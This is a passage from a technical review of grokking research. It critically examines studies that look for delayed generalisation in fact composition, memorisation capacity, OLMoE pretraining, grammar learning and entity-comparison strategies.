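In grokking on modular addition, the answer is a single token, so the ten-token calculation does not apply. Accuracy still has a threshold, which is crossed when the right answer's score overtakes the wrong one's. In the earlier example, where the two scores went from 5 and 8 to 7 and 6, the loss on these two answers would fall gradually from 3.05 to 0.31. In Nanda and colleagues' run, however, the test loss stayed high and then dropped sharply, so the accuracy threshold cannot explain the whole jump.

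Measurements inside the network address the metric objection more directly. Nanda and colleagues' restricted and excluded losses, the ring in the embeddings, the local learning coefficient and Bi and colleagues' order parameter do not depend on whether the top answer is correct. All of them change as networks generalise, so grokking involves a real reorganisation. But restricted loss begins to fall thousands of epochs before accuracy rises, so accuracy does make the change look more sudden than it is.

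Internal measurements also depend on a choice of scale. Because Bi and colleagues take a logarithm, an increase in the top five directions' share of the variance from 99% to 99.9% raises m by about as much as an increase from 50% to 91%. The logarithm therefore affects how strongly m varies between runs, and they used that variation to reject a smooth crossover. A true transition should still sharpen with p on another scale, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with the plain share of variance.

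## The search for grokking in language model pretraining

To identify grokking, researchers have to know when a network fits its training examples and when it succeeds on new ones. Both times are easy to find in modular addition because the network trains on the same sums thousands of times and researchers withhold the rest of the table. In pretraining, by contrast, a language model trains on most of its text about once, so its loss on each new batch already measures how well it predicts unseen text. It also never predicts ordinary prose almost perfectly. No single test set corresponds to its corpus, and benchmarks test subjects such as chemistry or code, while the model is trained only to predict the next token.

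Some researchers have trained models repeatedly on the same data, as in the arithmetic experiments, but with facts instead of sums. Others have redefined grokking so that they can look for it in ordinary pretraining.

### Combining stored facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer can combine two facts stored in its weights without writing out the intermediate step. For example, a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should complete "Barack's wife is born in" with 1964.

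The training data for an eight-layer transformer consisted of 40,000 facts, 20 random ones for each of 2,000 invented entities, and about 274,000 two-step combinations of those facts. The combinations used only 95% of the facts, so the model learned the other 5% individually but never saw them in a combination.

The model fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it answered at most 9.2% of the withheld combinations of familiar facts correctly. Its accuracy on them approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,000 passes through the data. On combinations of the other 5% of facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

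Wang and colleagues found the reason by swapping activations between inputs to see which swaps changed the answer. In the trained model, the lower layers look up Barack's wife and represent "Michelle" in the middle of the network. The upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth. The upper layers need their own copy of that fact, but training encourages them to store it only if it appears as the second step of some combination. A variant that shared weights between layers did better on unfamiliar facts.

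The result was different when the model had to compare two people's ages. It looked up both ages in the lower layers at the same time, so one copy of each fact was enough. After long training, it could also compare people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison.

The delay fits Varma and colleagues' efficiency explanation. Memorising everything requires storing about 314,000 items, whereas the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Increasing the number of combinations per fact widens this difference, and it also sped up generalisation. With 18 combinations per fact, accuracy on withheld combinations reached 96.7% before training accuracy levelled off, so the delay almost disappeared.

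Adding entities at the same ratio did not shorten the delay, and Wang and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size. This need not contradict the critical dataset size in modular addition, where extra sums increase the storage needed only for the memorised solution. In the composition task, doubling the number of entities doubles the storage needed for both solutions.

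*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions what grokking's long training adds. Transformers that share weights between layers learned early in training to combine familiar facts through the intermediate entity. Models trained directly on combining the unfamiliar facts used the same computation after much less training. Grokking therefore seems to have extended an existing computation to more facts.

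### How much a model can memorise

A language model can memorise only a small part of its corpus. To measure this limit, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from. The amount a model has memorised is

memorised bits = bits needed to encode the data − bits needed with the model's help

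Suppose a token is a random choice from 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to encode. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of 1/2, encoding it takes only 1 bit, so the model supplies the other 10. As the dataset grows, the total rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues estimate this at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with one billion parameters,

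1,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 3.6 billion bits = 450 million bytes

The weights themselves take up 2 billion bytes at 16 bits each. Each date of birth in the invented biographies is one of 67,200 possibilities and takes about 16 bits to store, so 3.6 billion bits would be enough for roughly 225 million dates.

A pretraining corpus is far larger. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with about a billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. Spread over that text, 3.6 billion bits comes to less than a thousandth of a bit per token.

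The estimate depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the procedure with random labels and its own small transformers and obtained 0.78 bits per parameter. At that rate, a one-billion-parameter model could store only about 98 million bytes.

Morris and colleagues distinguish unintended memorisation, which is information about a particular dataset, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produces such data. As they trained models on larger datasets of real text, unintended memorisation rose until it filled the models' capacity, then fell as the models began to generalise.

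The 2025 version called this the start of "grokking", but the abstract of the 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, does not use the word. The result comes from comparing models trained on different amounts of data, so it does not show that generalisation is delayed within one run. It does mean a large model can start to generalise without first memorising its whole corpus.

### Delays in OLMoE

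Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a delay in the pretraining of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token, so only about a billion parameters are active at a time.

They count a training text as memorised from checkpoint t if, at t and every later checkpoint,

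loss ≤ ε and |loss − final loss| ≤ δ

They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each subject so that 20% to 25% of texts qualified before the end of training. This is a loose definition of "memorised". For chemistry text, they tried values of ε from 1.5 to 2.0. An average loss of 1.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for each correct token, which is far too low for the model to recite a passage. The researchers acknowledge that a text can qualify before the model has trained on it.

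The researchers tested ten evenly spaced OLMoE checkpoints on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry. The raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so they first tuned each one briefly with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They also removed the 10% of questions that the model was most likely to have seen in training.

Li and colleagues did not find a single jump shared by all the data. Texts met the memorisation criterion at different times, and benchmark questions also became easy for the model at different times, so the researchers looked for "local grokking" in smaller groups. They grouped training texts by the checkpoint at which each text counted as memorised, and test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered each one reliably. They used a sentence-embedding model to measure how similar the groups were in meaning, and an algorithm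 to pair each training group with one test group so that the total similarity was as high as possible.

The conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), gives the delays for four pairs in mathematics.

| Training texts memorised at step | Matched questions reliably correct from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
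| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

The checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, so the first delay is the shortest that this method could detect.

### A jump built into the groups

The way Li and colleagues group the test questions guarantees a jump, because they assign each question to the earliest checkpoint from which the model answers it correctly more than 80% of the time, with at most one error.

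If the model had also answered a question in the step 490,000 group correctly at the previous checkpoint, step 370,000, including that answer would have added no errors and would not have lowered the average. The question would then have qualified at step 370,000 and joined the earlier group. The 490,000 group's accuracy therefore has to be 0% at step 370,000 and average more than 80% from step 490,000 onward, regardless of what happened inside the model.

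This can make steady progress look like a series of jumps. Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions, and the model learns to answer 100 more at each of nine checkpoints. Its overall accuracy rises in a straight line, but accuracy on each group of 100 goes from 0% to 100% in one step.

The grouping rule does not determine the delays in the same way, because groups are paired by meaning rather than time. But the four training groups come from the first four checkpoints, so most of the test groups they could be paired with come later. If each of the ten checkpoints had one test group and the pairing were random, all four delays would be positive about 26% of the time.

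The order of the pairs is more informative, because training groups that settled later matched questions that the model mastered later. Random pairing would produce this order only once in 24 tries. Perhaps harder texts resemble harder questions and the model needs longer for both, which would not require a hidden switch from memorising to generalising.

A fairer test would choose groups of questions by topic before looking at the model's answers, then follow every question in each group through training, including those the model never masters. Li and colleagues mainly analyse questions that OLMoE eventually answers reliably, so accuracy on them is bound to be high by the end of training.

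### Routing after the loss settles

The routing measurements do not depend on how the test questions were grouped. For each training text, the researchers rank the experts in every layer by the weight the router gives them and keep the top ones until their weights add up to 70%. These lists form the text's pathway. The distance between two pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, so a layer with experts 3, 1 and 5 is one substitution away from one with experts 3, 1 and 7.

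After texts met the memorisation criterion, the pathways of texts from the same subject became more alike. The change was largest in the early layers, while pathways diverged in the last layer. Transitions between layers also became smoother, as measured by pathway consistency, which compares the routing of a single text in neighbouring layers.

Distances between mathematics and code texts fluctuated without a clear trend, so the convergence did not affect all routing equally. OLMoE therefore kept changing how it processed these texts after its loss on them had settled. This resembles the plateau in modular addition, where the rule also develops while the visible scores stay flat.

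Li and colleagues also propose using these measures to monitor generalisation without running benchmarks. The measures' correlations with test accuracy ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value, much higher than those of the validation loss. However, the analysis includes only checkpoints after accuracy starts its lasting rise. For mathematics and chemistry, the reported rank correlation of 0.9487 is what four checkpoints give if two of them tie on one measure and the order otherwise agrees. With so few points, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly, so the step number might predict accuracy just as well.

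### Grammar learned phrase by phrase

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two other objections to the OLMoE study. The study tunes each checkpoint before testing, so it can't show that pretraining alone caused the changes. It also has no equivalent of the split between training and withheld examples.

They create such a split for grammar using BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each pair, they extract the shortest phrases that show the contrast, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". The pair counts as exposed if either phrase occurs word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. Even for an unexposed pair, the training text may contain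 other phrases that follow the same rule.

They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and tested them every 100 steps. The lag is

lag = step at which unexposed pairs reach 80% accuracy − step at which exposed pairs do

The table gives the lags for three runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

| Grammar test | Contrast | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Lag in steps |
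|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject and verb, changed verb | Paula references / Paula reference | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, changed subject | students perform / student perform | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular verb forms | the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
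| Sentences with "there" | there is soon to / there is willing to | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

The researchers checked whether any uneven split would produce such lags by randomly reassigning the pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. The real lag was significantly longer than the random ones in at least two runs of each test. A sixth test, which they left out of the main analysis, had no lag in any run, so the effect appeared in five of the six tests that met the selection criteria.

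This split is better than the one for OLMoE because it does not depend on when the model learns each example. But the exposed phrases probably contain words that are more common. A model may judge "this book" correctly before "this sketch" because it has seen "book" in many contexts, even if seeing the exact phrase made no difference. Random reassignment does not control for this, since it mixes common and rare words in both groups. Removing a random half of the phrases from the training text would test the effect of exposure directly.

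The improvement was also fairly gradual. For determiners and nouns, the researchers tracked

log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

which rose from −2.34 at step 200 to 0.23 at step 500 and 3.12 at step 2,000. Accuracy rose from 17% to 70% and then 90%. Attention changed as well. By the time the model had generalised, one head's attention from the noun to the determiner had grown by 0.81, out of a possible 1.

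Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking, but it differs from the arithmetic runs because the training loss was still falling and the lag was only a few hundred steps. The evidence supports a short head start for phrases that occur in the training text, but not a long period of memorisation.

### Is France larger than Brazil?

A rise in accuracy can also come from a change of strategy. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in the OLMo 2 training data. A model that picks the country it has seen more often will answer France, and so will one that always picks the country named first.

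To find out which strategy a checkpoint uses, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and fitted the equation

log-odds of choosing the first country = b₀ + b₁ · log(ratio of mentions) + b₂ · log(ratio of areas)

The constant b₀ measures a preference for the first or second position. The terms were then removed one at a time. If removing the ratio of mentions makes the model's choices much harder to predict, the model is probably relying on familiarity.

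They first trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of natural text, mixed with different amounts of correctly answered comparisons.

| Share of comparisons in the text | Strategies, in order |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Familiarity, then position |
| 0.1% | Familiarity, then position, then the correct answer |
| 1% | Familiarity, then the correct answer |

The effect of familiarity was strongest at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000 in every mixture. The model began to favour the correct answer at about step 2,500 in the mixture with 0.1% comparisons, and within the first 1,000 steps in the mixture with 1%. Gu and colleagues similarly found that a model learns facts only when they make up a large enough share of its training text.

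Chan and colleagues then changed how often countries appeared in the data. When they selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the familiarity phase became much weaker. The correct strategy appeared earliest when the countries were also evenly represented in the added comparisons. This experiment is stronger evidence that the data influences learning than a correlation across finished models would be. However, selecting text that mentions small countries more often also changes its topics, so frequency may not be the only cause.

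When the researchers withheld 20% of country pairs from a run with 1% comparisons, the model learned to answer those pairs too, so it had not simply memorised the comparisons. It could still have learned a ranking of countries from the other 80%, without storing their areas. The equation can't distinguish a learned ranking from stored areas, because the ratio of areas predicts the right answer in either case.

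The OLMo 2 models learned from natural text alone. The table shows their accuracy on country areas at comparable points in pretraining.

| Model | First checkpoint (3 to 9 billion tokens) | About 100 billion | About 400 billion | About 1 trillion | End (about 4 or 5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 59.8% | 52.3% | 50.5% | 45.9% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65.1% | 45.9% | 64.2% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
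| OLMo 2 13B | 66.7% | 57.3% | 61.9% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 56.4% | 61.3% | 73.1% | 79.8% | 84.5% |

Three of the four models start with accuracy well above the 50% expected from guessing and then get worse. Larger countries tend to appear more often in the training data, so choosing the more familiar country is right more than half the time. Accuracy falls when a model switches from this shortcut to choosing by position, even though it has not forgotten any areas. The correct strategy appears at about 400 billion tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion in the 13-billion-parameter one, but never appears in the two smaller models.

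The researchers also tested the largest model on other comparisons, including people's birth years and films' box-office earnings. They asked each question in two directions, such as which country is larger and which is smaller, making 18 versions. At the first checkpoint, familiarity was the strongest influence in 15 of them, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the familiar name is usually wrong. Some later phases did not appear, but those that did mostly followed the same order.

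This sequence differs from grokking because the model does not first fit a set of training comparisons and then generalise to new ones. The shifts are also less clean than the phase names suggest. Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was the more familiar country. OLMo 2's scores also rise and fall between checkpoints, though less than the scores in the OLMo 3 tests with misleading prompts.

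### False answers without a hallucination rate

None of these studies measures how often a model hallucinates when it answers freely. Morris and colleagues measure stored information, Muckatira and colleagues measure preferences between sentences, and the OLMoE study measures losses, routing and benchmark accuracy.

The entity comparisons come closer to measuring hallucination, because choosing France over Brazil amounts to a false claim. OLMo 2 32B answered 43.6% of the questions about country areas incorrectly at the first checkpoint and 15.5% at the last. But the model could only choose between two names, so it could not abstain or invent a third country. An open question such as "What is the area of Brazil?" would show whether the model had learned the figure or would make one up.

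In the composition task of Wang and colleagues, the model gave a false answer to every combination of facts it had learned only individually. Teaching it those facts again would not have helped, because the upper layers had no copy of them to use in the second step. The model also had no option to abstain, so the result does not show whether it could have recognised that it did not know the answer.
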